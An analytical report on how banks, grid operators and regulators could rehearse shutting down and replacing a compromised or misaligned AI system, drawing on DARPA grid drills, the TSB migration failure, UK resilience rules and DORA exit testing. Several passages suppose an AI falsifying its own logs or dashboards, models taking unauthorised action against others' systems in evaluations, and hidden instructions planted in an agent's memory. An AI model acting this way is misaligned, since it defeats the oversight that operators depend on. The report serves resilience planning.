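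DARPA regards that exercise as proof that the tools can catch threats on a grid. But its account includes no recovery times or detection rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the tools sped up a restart. The drills were also easier than a real emergency in some ways, because participants knew the dates, the load was tiny, and Liberty Eclipse lasted only a week, whereas the blackout it simulated had already lasted a month. However, the drills included an opponent who resisted the recovery, unlike a test of a single black-start generator.

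### Measurements an attacker cannot alter

Participants on Plum Island looked for "ground truth", meaning reliable knowledge of which lines had power and which breakers were closed. Gary Seifert, an engineer who helped build the site, got some of this information by walking between substations in the rain to check the readings. The research teams tried to get it remotely. They added a second layer of sensors and communications, separate from the utilities' own, and sent up a balloon to map where electricity was flowing.

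A short calculation shows why separate instruments matter so much. Suppose an operator wants to know whether a breaker is closed, and the screen shows "closed". Call that reading $r$. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{P(\text{closed}\mid r)}{P(\text{open}\mid r)}=\frac{P(r\mid\text{closed})}{P(r\mid\text{open})}\times\frac{P(\text{closed})}{P(\text{open})}.$$

A crude instrument that the attacker cannot reach is more useful to an operator than any number of precise ones under the attacker's control. The likelihood ratio shows why. For a reading of "closed", it is the probability of that reading if the breaker is closed, divided by the probability if it is open. If an attacker has fixed the screen to show "closed" whatever the breaker's position, the ratio is 1 and the operator learns nothing about the breaker, even from ten more screens fed by the same data. If a separate meter that is wrong one time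 in a hundred reads "closed", the ratio is 0.99/0.01, or 99, which turns even odds that the breaker is closed into 99 to 1.

One device tested on the island, a sensor built by the research company Perspecta Labs, applied this idea to software. It picks up a grid controller's faint radio emissions from a distance and compares them with those the controller's normal software produces. Because the sensor does not rely on the controller's own reports, malware cannot evade it just by falsifying them. The sensor performed poorly in its first exercise, when it was neither weatherproof nor well tuned, but DARPA reports that by the last exercise it was reliable enough to supply alerts to the defenders.

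Monitoring meant to be independent of compromised controls can still depend on insecure sensors. Control Global's *Can the grid be restarted after a cyber attack* argues that DARPA's special sensors still relied on the ordinary, insecure ones inside equipment such as diesel generators. A faulty temperature sensor can stop a turbine from restarting even under manual control. A secure channel does not protect against an attacker who can falsify the original measurement.

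The defenders needed independent communications for the same reason. RADICS teams built emergency networks, isolated from the compromised ones, so that responders could coordinate without the attacker interfering. A hospital whose AI system manages staff rotas and messages would also need a separate way to contact staff, which could be as simple as a printed list of telephone numbers.

The main lesson for operators of AI systems is that they need a source of information that the suspect system cannot alter. The operator of a grid battery can install a separate meter that the AI has no permission to configure. A bank can keep tamper-evident logs and compare its payment records with those of the receiving banks. Asking the AI what it did, or reading a dashboard that it fills in, is not an independent check, because the AI could falsify either one. After the Ukrainian attack, CISA advised companies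 to plan on the assumption that the control system is actively working against safe operation. That advice was about hacked industrial software, but it applies equally to a misaligned AI system.

AI operators have a harder problem than grid operators in one respect, because they can't check whether a decision was right the way someone standing beside a breaker can check whether it is open or closed. Independent records can establish what the AI did, but people still have to judge whether a payment was fraudulent or a patient should have been seen sooner, which is why a look-back review takes so long.

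### What other exercises actually operate

GridEx, the largest grid-security exercise in North America, reaches far more organisations than Plum Island did. According to the American Public Power Association, more than 370 took part in GridEx VIII on 18 and 19 November 2025, 48% more than in 2023. They worked through their emergency plans against a simulated attack, and a tabletop exercise followed on 20 November. This is a good test of whether hundreds of companies and agencies can coordinate, but the public grid stayed on throughout, and nobody had to decide whether a real substation was safe to reconnect.

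Locked Shields, which the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn runs every year, has a live attacking team. National teams defend the computer networks of a fictional country, including simulated power systems. They operate real software and lose it if they defend it badly, which makes the exercise a closer model for removing an AI system than GridEx is. The teams learn less about the physical side of a restart, such as whether a generator stays stable when load is added.

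MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, held an exercise on attacks against critical infrastructure with about 200 participants from 70 organisations. The exercise was a discussion, so it had the same limits as any tabletop exercise.

### Cost and reuse

Drills like those on Plum Island are expensive and rare. Bloomberg Businessweek counted only 15 participating utilities, and most of their staff stopped coming when the programme ended. Lynn worried that the staff would lose their new skills.

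The cost looks more reasonable when spread over several uses. Much of the $118 million paid for research, and DARPA used the test grid for a series of exercises, each harder than the last. A second DARPA programme, which produced the radio sensor, used it too. According to its *Liberty Eclipse* page, the Department of Energy has since turned Liberty Eclipse into an annual full-scale exercise for the energy sector. Idaho National Laboratory traces that training back to DARPA's 2018 project. However, each event has room for only a few teams, and a utility that has practised on a shared grid still hasn't tested its own equipment.

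Several banks could practise removing AI systems at a shared site, which would not need substations or a remote location. They could take turns on one isolated payment system with invented customers, with their own analysts taking over from the AI and a hired team acting as the opponent. The organisers could move the hidden fault between visits so that no bank would know where to look.

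## The TSB migration and UK impact tolerances

Over the weekend of 20 to 22 April 2018, the British retail bank TSB moved about five million customers from one banking platform to another. The old platform worked, no attacker was interfering, and TSB had spent more than two years preparing the new one. Even so, many customers couldn't use their accounts properly for days, and the bank did not return to normal until December. The problems arose when TSB put the new platform into use, a step that grid operators mostly avoid when they restart their own equipment.

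UK regulators have since required financial firms to set a limit on how long each important service may be down and to test whether they can stay within it. The regulators also run industry-wide exercises. Those planned for late 2026 and 2027 include advanced AI, though mainly as a tool for attackers.

### Why TSB changed platforms

TSB separated from Lloyds Banking Group in 2014 but kept renting Lloyds's IT systems, which its contract allowed until 2024. The Spanish bank Sabadell bought TSB in 2015 and planned to move it to Proteo, a platform to which Sabadell had already moved seven other banks. Sabadell expected the move to save about £160 million a year. Its IT subsidiary, SABIS, built a British version called Proteo4UK in two new data centres.

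Two regulators investigated what followed. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers, and its *Final Notice* (2022) describes hour by hour what TSB's customers went through. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, checks that banks are sound, and its *Final Notice* (2022) has more on the decisions made beforehand. TSB also commissioned a 262-page review from the law firm Slaughter and May. Computer Weekly's *TSB programme pulled apart in report on IT meltdown* quotes the review's criticisms at length.

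The contract also allowed TSB to leave Lloyds by having the existing platform copied and hiring a new company to run it. Outside advisers preferred this option in 2014, and TSB's board agreed. When the board turned towards Proteo4UK in December 2015, it kept the copy option in reserve. According to minutes quoted by the PRA, directors feared that if they gave it up and the migration did not work, the bank would be left "without an IT infrastructure".

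### Phases, parallel running and the way back

A firm can replace a system in phases, moving one group of customers or products at a time and fixing what goes wrong before it moves the next. It can also run the old and new systems in parallel on the same work, with staff comparing the results and customers getting the old system's answers until the firm trusts the new one. Both methods keep the old system working. A single cutover, or "big bang", moves everyone at once.

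Slaughter and May accepted that a single cutover is the fastest, cheapest and least complex method, but criticised TSB for not thinking hard enough about the risks and not showing its board the alternatives. The PRA lists TSB's reasons for avoiding a staged move as the cost, the difficulty of splitting a bank between platforms run by different companies, and a belief that Lloyds would resist. A staged move would also have stopped customers from seeing all their accounts in one place. TSB did move some functions early, including cash machines and the mobile app. Several of these moves led to faults that were slow to fix, but TSB was reassured by its belief that the platform would mature before the main migration.

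IBM, which TSB brought in to help after the migration, described a similar project it had handled. The client ran several trial migrations, rolled each one back and fixed the faults. It then opened the new platform to the project team, then other staff, then selected customers and finally everyone.

Every replacement has a point after which there is no practical way back. The old system is a usable fallback only while its records are up to date. Once customers start making payments on the new system, going back means copying a growing number of payments into the old one. TSB passed two such points. On 12 April it gave Lloyds formal notice, which ended TSB's right to a copy of the old platform. Ten days later it completed the data migration, after which returning to Lloyds was essentially impossible. TSB served the notice six days before its board met to decide whether the bank was ready.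 When the board approved the notice, none of the executives had finished the written statements meant to confirm readiness.

A bank that removes a misaligned or compromised AI system starts beyond this point, and it won't have had two years to prepare. It can still use a form of parallel running, in which the replacement processes real cases without any power to act on them while analysts make the decisions. The bank should compare the replacement with the analysts rather than the old AI, because a close match with the old AI might only mean that the new one makes the same bad decisions.

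### The data centre that TSB left out

Proteo4UK's two data centres were supposed to serve customers at the same time (an active-active configuration), so that if one failed the other could carry on. TSB had planned to test both centres together under heavy load, but in the weeks before the migration SABIS proposed testing only one, and TSB's IT department agreed. The PRA found that the department made this decision informally, did not document it and did not tell the committee responsible for testing.

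Tech Monitor quotes Slaughter and May's finding that TSB had no separate environment for this kind of performance test, so it used equipment that was already supporting live services. The department was trying to protect customers, because testing both centres at full load might have disrupted those services. TSB considered that risk but not the risk of leaving the test out, so nobody asked whether to delay the migration or run the test at a quieter time.

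According to TSB (2019), the specification required the two centres to be identical, but some of their settings differed. These errors cut off customers using the app and the website. The FCA concluded that the abandoned test would probably have found a problem of this kind.

An operator that objects to a live drill because it might disrupt the service is reasoning as TSB's IT department did. The harm from the drill is easy to picture and has a date, while the harm from skipping it is larger but uncertain and comes later, perhaps when someone else is in charge. A firm can correct for this by recording every cancelled test in its risk register and naming a person who must accept the risk.

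### Rehearsals that were too small and too short

TSB rehearsed a great deal. Its board counted nine successful dress rehearsals and early transitions, as well as a pilot with more than 1,600 employees. The rehearsals concentrated on transferring the data, and that part of the migration worked. TSB says every customer's account arrived "to the penny".

The pilot was too small, which Slaughter and May also concluded about TSB's live trials in general. A short calculation shows by how much. If a fault affects a fraction $p$ of customers, the chance that a pilot of $n$ randomly chosen people includes at least one of them is

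$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

After the launch, 440 customers saw account details that they should not have been able to see online, mostly those of relatives. Out of 5.2 million customers, that makes $p$ about 0.000085. A pilot of 1,600 then has only a 13% chance of including anyone with the problem, and TSB would have needed about 35,000 people for a 95% chance. (The true fraction may have been higher, because TSB took the website down soon after the first reports. Employees are also not a random sample.)

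Faults that depend on load are worse, because no pilot of this size can find them. On the first Monday, customers tried to log in about 900,000 times. A platform that runs out of memory under that load may still work well for 1,600 people. Similarly, a bank that tries out a replacement AI on 1% of its payments will learn a good deal about how often the AI makes mistakes but very little about whether it can handle the full volume.

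TSB also ran exercises for the most serious incidents, which it called "Gold" incidents. Only senior executives took part, and the exercises assumed that staff would fix any problem within a few days. The incident playbooks covered the first 48 hours. SABIS relied on 85 outside suppliers, and the PRA found that a rehearsal involving TSB, SABIS and the important suppliers could have revealed that they had no working routine for handling incidents together.

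TSB told the FCA that it would not have gone ahead with the migration if it had thought a failure on this scale could happen. That is no doubt true, and it also explains why TSB had no plan for one, since a firm that prepares only for the failures it expects will be unprepared when an unexpected one happens.

### April to December 2018

Internet and telephone banking went live by 6 p.m. on Sunday 22 April, and the mobile app followed at 6.45 p.m. Problems appeared immediately, and at 7 p.m. TSB took all its digital services down to find out why customers were seeing other people's accounts. It brought them back at 2 a.m.

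On Monday about 10% of attempts to log in to internet banking succeeded. On the app, the login success rate rose from about 65% to 80% during the day. Once customers had logged in, 48% of the payments they attempted on the app failed, as did 59% of those on the website.

Customers who could not get online phoned TSB instead. TSB had prepared for up to 50% more calls than usual, but calls also took longer, and the FCA estimates that demand on the telephone service roughly quadrupled. A configuration error left TSB with only about a quarter of the telephone lines it should have had. Callers who reached the automated menu waited about 90 minutes, and 70% gave up. Other customers went to branches, where the new software was crashing, card readers at the counter did not work, and staff could not print withdrawal slips.

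TSB's telephone lines and branches were the fallback for its digital services. They failed partly because of the extra load and partly because they had moved to new systems on the same weekend. A hospital or bank planning to fall back on staff should check which systems those staff depend on. If the analysts who are to replace an AI system read their cases on a screen run by the same supplier, they can't do that work once the supplier is removed.

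Digital services remained "unstable and almost unusable" until Thursday, according to Slaughter and May. Long telephone waits lasted into June. Fraudsters exploited the confusion, and Computer Weekly reports that attacks on customers peaked at 70 times their normal level. TSB's playbooks covered two days, but the bank did not return to business as usual until 10 December, 232 days after the launch.

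TSB received 225,492 complaints and took almost a year to deal with them. It paid customers £32.7 million in redress. Lunn (2019), in *TSB board “lacked common sense” before IT meltdown*, puts the total cost at about £330 million and the number of customers unable to bank online at up to 1.9 million. According to the Bank of England, the FCA fined TSB £29.75 million and the PRA fined it £18.9 million, a total of £48.65 million. TSB would have paid £69.5 million if it had not settled early. In 2023 the PRA also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 (PRA, *Final Notice*, 2023).

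TSB's board disputes parts of this history. It says the evidence it had pointed to readiness, and that Slaughter and May gave too little weight to the mismatch between the data centres. The first point is partly fair, but some of that evidence was weak. SABIS had supplied a letter expressing confidence in the platform before it had finished the tests, and some of its suppliers had confirmed their readiness with caveats. The regulators describe these assurances as partly statements of good intention.

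### How the UK rules work

The FCA and the PRA published their current operational resilience rules in 2021. Most of the work on them followed the TSB failure, though the PRA points out that they build on older duties. The rules cover banks, insurers, payment firms and others. The EU has a comparable law, DORA.

A firm begins by identifying its important business services. These are services it provides to people outside the firm that, if disrupted, could cause intolerable harm to customers, endanger the firm or threaten the financial system. Sending money to another person's account would qualify, but a fraud-screening model would not, because it is a system and not a service. A bank therefore sets limits for its services rather than for the loss of its AI. It has to work out which services would suffer without the AI, and how long each could be disrupted before the harm became intolerable.

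For each service, the firm then sets an impact tolerance, the longest disruption it may plan to allow. The tolerance must include a length of time, and the firm can add other measures, such as the number of customers affected or the value of delayed payments. The FCA sets the limit at the point where harm becomes intolerable, meaning that customers can't easily recover from it. Losing a house purchase because the deposit did not arrive may be intolerable, whereas having to queue at a branch is an inconvenience.

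The firm then maps the people, processes, technology, buildings and information that each service needs, including those that belong to suppliers. The map ought to include any AI system the service uses, along with the company that provides the model and the cloud it runs on. A thorough map would have shown TSB that its telephone service and branches shared weaknesses with its website.

The firm tests its services against "severe but plausible" scenarios. It has to assume the disruption has happened, however unlikely the firm has made it, and ask whether it could stay within the tolerance. The FCA suggests scenarios such as corrupted data, the loss of key staff and the failure of a supplier. The firm records the results in a self-assessment, which its board approves, and fixes the weaknesses it finds.

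The rules took effect on 31 March 2022, and firms had to name their services and set their tolerances by that date. Their grace period for showing that they could stay within those tolerances ended on 31 March 2025.

The FCA also advises that a firm should generally not bring a service back within its tolerance if doing so would increase the harm to customers. Without this exception, a bank that had shut down a suspect AI system would have a regulatory reason to switch it back on as it approached its limit.

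Judging which scenarios are plausible remains the weak point. Each firm chooses its own scenarios, and in 2018 TSB did not think its own failure plausible. Supervisors can challenge the choice, but they may know no better than the bank what a misaligned model might do. A bank can avoid some of this argument by leaving the cause out of the scenario and testing what happens if nobody can use the AI system from nine o'clock the next morning.

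### A worked tolerance

How a bank defines disruption can matter more than how many hours of it the bank tolerates. Before the migration, TSB judged that losing SABIS's or Lloyds's services for more than 24 hours would materially affect its business. If it had used that judgment to set a 24-hour tolerance for online banking, and had counted only complete shutdowns, it would have stayed within the tolerance during a week when most attempts to log in to its website could fail. Its digital services were entirely down for seven hours from Sunday evening and for 17 hours from 10 a.m. on Tuesday, so neither shutdown exceeded 24 hours.

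A better tolerance measures the service customers receive. Suppose a hypothetical bank receives 10,000 payment instructions an hour, day and night, and promises that no payment will wait more than 24 hours. The bank shuts down the AI system that screens payments for fraud and needs four hours to start its fallback, a mixture of older software and analysts that can screen 7,000 payments an hour in the order they arrived.

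On a simple reading the bank has restored the service in four hours and has 20 to spare. But the fallback is slower than the flow of new payments, so the queue keeps growing. A payment that arrives $t$ hours after the shutdown is number $10{,}000t$ in the queue and leaves it after $4 + 10{,}000t/7{,}000$ hours. Its wait is therefore

$$w(t) = 4 + \frac{10{,}000\,t}{7{,}000} - t \approx 4 + 0.43\,t.$$

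The wait reaches 24 hours for payments that arrive about 47 hours after the shutdown, so the bank breaks its promise at about 71 hours. If the bank had run the drill for only an afternoon, it would have recorded a success because the drill would have ended before the delays grew that long.

The bank could hire and train more analysts, or check small payments to familiar recipients less thoroughly, which would let some fraud through. It could screen urgent payments first, although some of the others would then pass the 24-hour mark sooner. Or it could have a replacement ready within three days. Each option has drawbacks, and a tolerance is useful largely because it makes the bank choose before the emergency.

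### What the UK exercises test

Firms test their own impact tolerances. The Bank of England and the industry also run exercises that involve many firms at once or subject a single firm to a real attack.

| Exercise | Scenario | What participants do |
|---|---|---|
| CBEST | Attack by the kinds of intruder a particular firm faces | Hired testers break into the firm's live systems |
| 2022 stress test | Corrupted data in a retail payment scheme | Firms model the effects |
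| 2024 stress test | Disruption to wholesale financial services | Firms supply data and discuss their responses |
| October 2026 simulation | Disruption to a global cloud provider | Firms and authorities work through a simulated incident |
| 2026 stress test | Disruption to a cloud provider and other suppliers | Firms explore the effects |
| December 2026 exercise | Several simultaneous incidents involving frontier AI | Authorities practise coordinating their responses |
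| 2027 stress test | Disruption involving frontier AI | Firms examine how they would respond and restore services |

CBEST comes closest to the drills on Plum Island. Specialists study who might want to attack the firm and how, and a second team then tries those methods on its real systems. Only a few people at the firm know about the test, so its security staff have to notice the intruders themselves. But the testers stop before they do damage, so nobody has to shut down an important system or run the service without it. The Bank's summaries of past tests list basic weaknesses, such as badly protected passwords and excessive access rights. Staff would have to find and revoke those same access rights to isolate an AI system.

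SIMEX is a sector-wide simulation in which firms and authorities respond to a developing incident while real payments continue. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, an industry body that the Bank co-chairs, held the latest one in October 2026. Like GridEx, it tests coordination but can't show whether any one firm could run its payments from another cloud.

The stress tests are mostly desk work and firms take part voluntarily, but the findings are useful for planning a removal. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes the 2022 test, in which firms modelled a disruption that damaged the accuracy of payment data. Of all the tests, this one is closest to a compromised AI system, because the service is running but nobody can trust its records. The Bank concluded that firms should prepare other ways to deliver a payment, as well as ways to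 reduce the harm, such as giving customers credit. The invented bank above could extend overdrafts to customers whose wages are stuck in the queue. After this test, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the whole financial system, changed its impact tolerance for payments.

The 2024 test raised the problem that when one institution has a cyber incident, others may protect themselves by cutting their links to it, which may stop payments that the wider system needs. The Bank of England wants firms to understand these links well enough to keep the safer ones open. A bank isolating an AI system faces a similar choice, since cutting every connection gives the most protection from the AI but also disrupts the service most. The FCA also confirmed how its duty to treat customers fairly applies when firms prioritise payments that matter for financial stability. A bank with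 a slow fallback would need this guidance from the first day, because it would have to choose which payments to process first.

The 2026 stress test uses a scenario aligned with the SIMEX simulation, and the Bank plans to publish the findings in summer 2027.

### AI as the attacker's tool

Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank will include frontier AI (the most capable current models) in its 2027 stress test. The test will cover sophisticated cyber incidents and the disruption that follows them. The authorities' exercise in December also concerns cyber incidents. In both, AI features mainly as a tool that makes attackers faster or more skilful. Business Quarter's phrase for the 2027 test, "AI-related operational disruption", could include the failure of a bank's own AI, but the published plans do not include a bank taking an AI system out of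 service.

Earlier preparations had the same emphasis. The industry group's AI taskforce has published two severe but plausible scenarios for firms to test themselves against, both involving attackers who use new AI technology. In 2026 the Bank and the FCA also ran their fourth survey of AI in financial services. Business Quarter reports that 88% of firms responding to the regulators' research expected frontier AI's cybersecurity capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

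This emphasis is understandable given the concerns of Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, who also chairs the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks for the G20 countries. In August he called the cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system and urged firms to prepare for disruption at several institutions at once, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. Martin also notes that the warning followed safety evaluations in which advanced models took unauthorised action against other organisations' systems. Those models were not working for criminals, so a scenario that assumes a human attacker behind every AI would miss that sort of incident.

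Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in November the Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned about increasingly autonomous systems in payments, trading and investment. The committee is concerned that many AI agents might react to the same information in the same way and make markets more volatile. If that happened, regulators might well want several firms to switch off their agents on the same afternoon. None of the exercises in the table rehearses such an order.

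The October cloud scenario would be the easiest to adapt. A bank that loses its cloud provider probably loses any AI that runs there, so it already has to find out which services stop and who can do the work. The organisers could change the scenario so that the cloud runs normally but nobody can trust the model. The exercise would still be a simulation, but unlike in a supplier's outage, staff would have to decide to shut down a system that appears to work, and they could not simply wait for it to come back.

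### The Treasury Committee and the Bank

In early 2026, Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the UK's financial authorities of taking a "wait and see" approach to AI in finance. It called on the Bank and the FCA to run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks that AI might cause. It also wanted the Treasury to designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties by the end of 2026. Designation puts a supplier under the financial regulators' direct oversight because its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system.

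The Bank rejected the accusation. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, described its work, including industry meetings, guidance on managing the risks of models, and research with other countries on whether AI traders might all move in the same direction. She agreed that stress tests were valuable and said the Bank was working to include AI scenarios in its cyber and operational testing. She also argued that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in a way that threatened the whole system, but that the risk might rise quickly.

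Eight months later the Bank had announced the 2027 scenario, so Breeden's promise had some substance. But the Committee had asked for tests of market shocks that AI might drive, and the Bank's first AI scenario is about cyber incidents. "Wait and see" still seems a fair description of how the exercises treat banks' own AI systems, though not of the Bank's research. Waiting is partly justified while few banks let AI act alone. However, TSB's experience suggests that a bank needs a long time to prepare a replacement and will get little warning that it needs one.

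Breeden replied that the decision on designation belonged to the Treasury, which had designated nobody so far and was still gathering evidence. A designated AI company would have to test its own resilience and rehearse incidents with the firms it serves. This work would help a bank when its supplier had an outage and wanted to restore the service, but it would help less if the bank had lost confidence in the supplier's model, because the bank would then need to keep its payments moving without the supplier's cooperation.

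## Testing the exit from a technology supplier under DORA

UK impact tolerances limit how long a service may be down. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to financial firms since January 2025, requires them to document and test an exit plan for leaving a technology supplier permanently without interrupting their services. If a bank's fraud or loan agent runs on another company's model, testing the exit plan could come close to rehearsing a removal. How close depends on what counts as a test, which DORA leaves largely open.

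### What DORA requires

The strictest duties apply to technology that supports a "critical or important function", one whose disruption would materially harm the firm's finances, the continuity of its services or its compliance with the law. An agent that screens every payment for fraud almost certainly supports such a function, while one that summarises meetings probably doesn't.

The text of DORA on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, contains these testing duties, some of which are lighter for the smallest firms:

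| Article | What firms must test | How often |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Continuity and recovery plans | At least yearly, and after substantive changes to critical systems |
| 12 | Backup and restoration procedures | Periodically |
| 24 and 25 | All systems that support critical or important functions | At least yearly |
| 26 and 27 | Live systems, against hired attackers (only firms that regulators select) | At least every three years |
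| 28(8) | Exit plans | "Sufficiently", with periodic review |

Most firms' tests under Article 11 must include cyberattacks and a switch from the main system to its backup. A bank could meet the switching requirement by moving its fraud agent from one data centre to another, but if both run the same misaligned model, the fault remains. Article 12 is more useful against a compromised system. A firm that restores backup data on its own systems must use equipment separate from the original. Firms must also check the integrity of their data after any incident. Article 9 requires firms to design network connections that they can cut instantly, which helps to isolate an agent, but the firm still needs someone to do the agent's work.

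The tests that satisfy Articles 24 and 25 range from questionnaires to end-to-end trials. The threat-led penetration tests in Articles 26 and 27 are much tougher and resemble the UK's CBEST. Suppliers of critical services must cooperate with them. Several firms can share one test of a common supplier, which would suit a model developer that serves dozens of banks. Like CBEST, though, these tests don't show how a bank would manage without its fraud agent.

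Article 28(8) requires a firm to be able to leave a supplier without disrupting its business, falling short of its regulatory duties or giving clients a worse service. The firm must also identify alternatives and plan how to move its data to them.

Article 30 supports this by requiring contracts for critical services to include a transition period, in which the supplier keeps providing the service while the firm moves elsewhere. Transition periods work well when a supplier raises its prices or discontinues a product. They are much less useful to a bank that has shut down an AI agent because it no longer trusts the model, since they extend a service the bank wants to stop using. The bank might still use the time to retrieve records or to run a different model from the same supplier.

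### What counts as testing an exit plan

One of the technical standards under DORA adds that an exit plan must be realistic and feasible, be based on plausible scenarios and reasonable assumptions, and have a timetable that fits the contract. In its guide to cloud outsourcing, the European Central Bank (ECB, 2025), which directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area, recommends at least an in-depth desktop review by people who know cloud technology. It also recommends that banks walk through the tasks with the staff who would do them, periodically test the most critical steps of the migration, and have somebody who did not write the plan check that it is feasible.

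The guide does not call for a bank to switch a live service to another supplier, so a bank could follow all this advice without ever screening a day's payments with a different model.

A desktop review is still worth doing because it might reveal that the contract gives three months' notice when the plan needs six. In a trial migration, staff copy the data and software to the new supplier and run the software there on past payments. They might find that the new supplier caps the bank's usage at a tenth of what it needs. Only a live switch would show how analysts cope when the new model flags different payments from the old one.

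None of these methods includes an attacker unless the bank adds one. DORA treats penetration tests and exit tests as separate duties, but a bank could combine them. Before a trial migration, hired testers could plant a harmless hidden instruction in a test copy of the agent's memory. If the instruction turns up in the replacement, the migration plan would have carried over a real compromise too. To test the exit in live operation, the bank could move one type of payment to the new supplier for a month and revoke the old agent's access to those payments.

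The ECB's guide is not legally binding, and parts of it go further than the law. The law firm CMS's commentary, *ECB issues new guidance on outsourcing cloud services*, points out that DORA requires firms to test their own recovery plans, while the guide says they should also assess their cloud suppliers' plans and tests. A bank that tested only its own plans could argue that it had still complied with DORA.

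Supervisors have published little about how good existing exit plans are. The ECB reports "deficiencies" in how banks outsource technology but does not estimate how many of their exit plans would work. It identifies two weaknesses that would hamper an exit. Banks and cloud suppliers often leave it unclear who manages access rights, settings and encryption keys. Most banks also rely solely on suppliers' statements and outside certificates for information about how those suppliers work internally.

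*Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that the ECB and the Bank of England feared AI could disrupt markets sooner than they had expected, so they were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. The report relies on three unnamed people and concerns recovery in general, so it is only indirect evidence about exit plans.

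### The gap between the continuity plan and the exit plan

According to the ECB, continuity measures should keep a service going in the short term and exit plans should do so in the long term. The continuity measures have to last until the replacement is working. Suppose a bank's continuity plan has analysts and older software screening payments for ten days, while its exit plan allows seven months to move to a new model. Each plan may pass its own review, particularly if different departments wrote them, but together they leave about 200 days without proper payment screening.

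A test that assumes an orderly exit will miss this gap, because the transition period normally fills it. The ECB warns that a cloud supplier is technically able to cut off any customer at any time, in a way that prevents the bank or another supplier from resuming the service. It advises banks to prepare for this and to keep any disruption within the maximum downtime they have set themselves. It also recommends considering legal and political risks, including sanctions, in the countries where suppliers operate. Politics can end a customer's relationship with a model developer, as it did when the Pentagon removed Claude in 2026.

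A bank could lengthen the fallback by hiring agency analysts. DORA would not normally cover that contract, because the agency supplies people, not technology. Morrison Foerster's *EBA Publishes Updated Guidelines on Third-Party Risk Management* (2026) describes the separate guidelines that the European Banking Authority published for such suppliers in September 2026. The bank would need to make sure that its plans under DORA and its plans under these guidelines assumed the same emergency.

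### Moving a fraud agent to another model

A bank might use an outside developer's model to run a fraud agent that reads each suspicious payment, looks up the customer's history, and then releases the payment, blocks it or passes it to an analyst. Changing the model is technically quick, because developers offer their models through broadly similar interfaces. But much of what makes the agent useful to the bank was built around the old model.

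The bank can copy the prompts, the written instructions that tell the agent how to behave, in minutes, but they may not work the same way with a new model. Staff will have adjusted the wording over months to suit the old model, and the new one may apply "refer unusual cases" so broadly that analysts receive three times as many cases.

The tool connections, which let the agent read account records and block payments, need new credentials and probably some new software. Engineers also have to revoke the old credentials, a step that a plan written for a commercial change of supplier could easily leave until last.

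If the bank has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on the bank's own cases), it probably can't take the resulting model to another supplier. Article 30 entitles the bank to get its data back in an accessible format, but it is doubtful that this includes the changes training made to the developer's model. The bank can train the replacement on the same cases if it kept them. However, if the old agent's decisions were used as the correct answers for those cases, the new model will learn the old one's mistakes, including any that an attacker planted.

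Evaluation sets have the same weakness. These are cases with known answers, which the bank uses to check that a model is good enough. They are probably the most valuable thing to have ready, because without them nobody can tell whether the replacement works. People should decide the answers independently of the agent, and the bank should store them where the agent can't read or change them.

Before signing a contract for a critical service, a firm must investigate the supplier, assess the risks, including the risk of depending too heavily on one company, and tell its regulator about the planned contract in good time. The bank's own risk committee will also want to see test results, and a loan agent will probably need checks for unfair discrimination. A bank can do much of this work before an emergency. The ECB recommends keeping an up-to-date list of qualified alternative suppliers, but having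 a contract signed and an assessment finished in advance would save far more time.

Staff habits take longest to change, and no contract covers them. Analysts learn which of the old agent's recommendations to doubt. A new agent makes different mistakes, and for the first few weeks the analysts will still be looking for the old agent's mistakes.

### A second model on the same cloud

Many cloud companies sell models from several developers through one account. A bank can easily keep a second model ready this way, because its data, tool connections and security settings stay where they are. Switching to that model is a reasonable way to replace a bad one if the rest of the system is sound, but it is a weak way to exit a supplier because both models depend on the same cloud.

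Let $c$ be the probability that the bank cannot use a given cloud on a given day, and $m$ the probability that it cannot use a given model even though the cloud is working. Suppose for the moment that all these failures are independent. The probability of having no usable model is then

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{one model:}\quad & c+(1-c)\,m,\\
\text{two models, one cloud:}\quad & c+(1-c)\,m^2,\\
\text{two models, two clouds:}\quad & \bigl(c+(1-c)\,m\bigr)^2.
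\end{aligned}
$$

If $c$ is 1% and $m$ is 2% (both invented values), the risk is about 3% with one model, 1% with two models on one cloud and 0.09% with two models on separate clouds. Even a second model that never failed could not bring the risk below 1% if it ran on the same cloud.

Real failures are less independent than this. Two cloud providers may rent space in the same data centre, and the ECB counts a second supplier as a resilience measure only if the two suppliers' locations do not overlap. A malicious document that works against one model may also work against the other. An attacker who steals an administrator's password for the cloud account can probably interfere with both models, and with the logs investigators would need.

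Article 29 of DORA covers part of this problem by requiring a firm to consider whether a new contract would leave it with several critical services from the same supplier or from closely connected ones. Two developers may look unconnected while both sell through one cloud, so the bank has to trace the whole supply chain. If it bought the fraud agent from a software company that uses the developer's model, it may have no contract with the developer. A simple test is to block the entire cloud account and see whether the second model still responds.

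### Which suppliers the EU oversees

DORA also puts some suppliers under direct EU oversight. On 18 November 2025 the three European supervisory authorities, which cover banking, insurance and securities markets, designated 19 suppliers as critical. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) says they started from the registers of technology contracts that financial firms must keep. The list includes cloud companies, data centres, network providers and makers of specialist financial technology, according to *DORA* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

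No specialist AI developer is on the list of critical suppliers designated under DORA. Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still outside the regime on 3 December 2026. At a conference in Paris the day before, officials indicated that such companies were likely to meet the criteria in future. Marc Andries, the joint oversight director for DORA, indicated that AI companies were interested in joining, but there is no timetable. A supplier can apply to be designated, and the authorities then have six months to decide.

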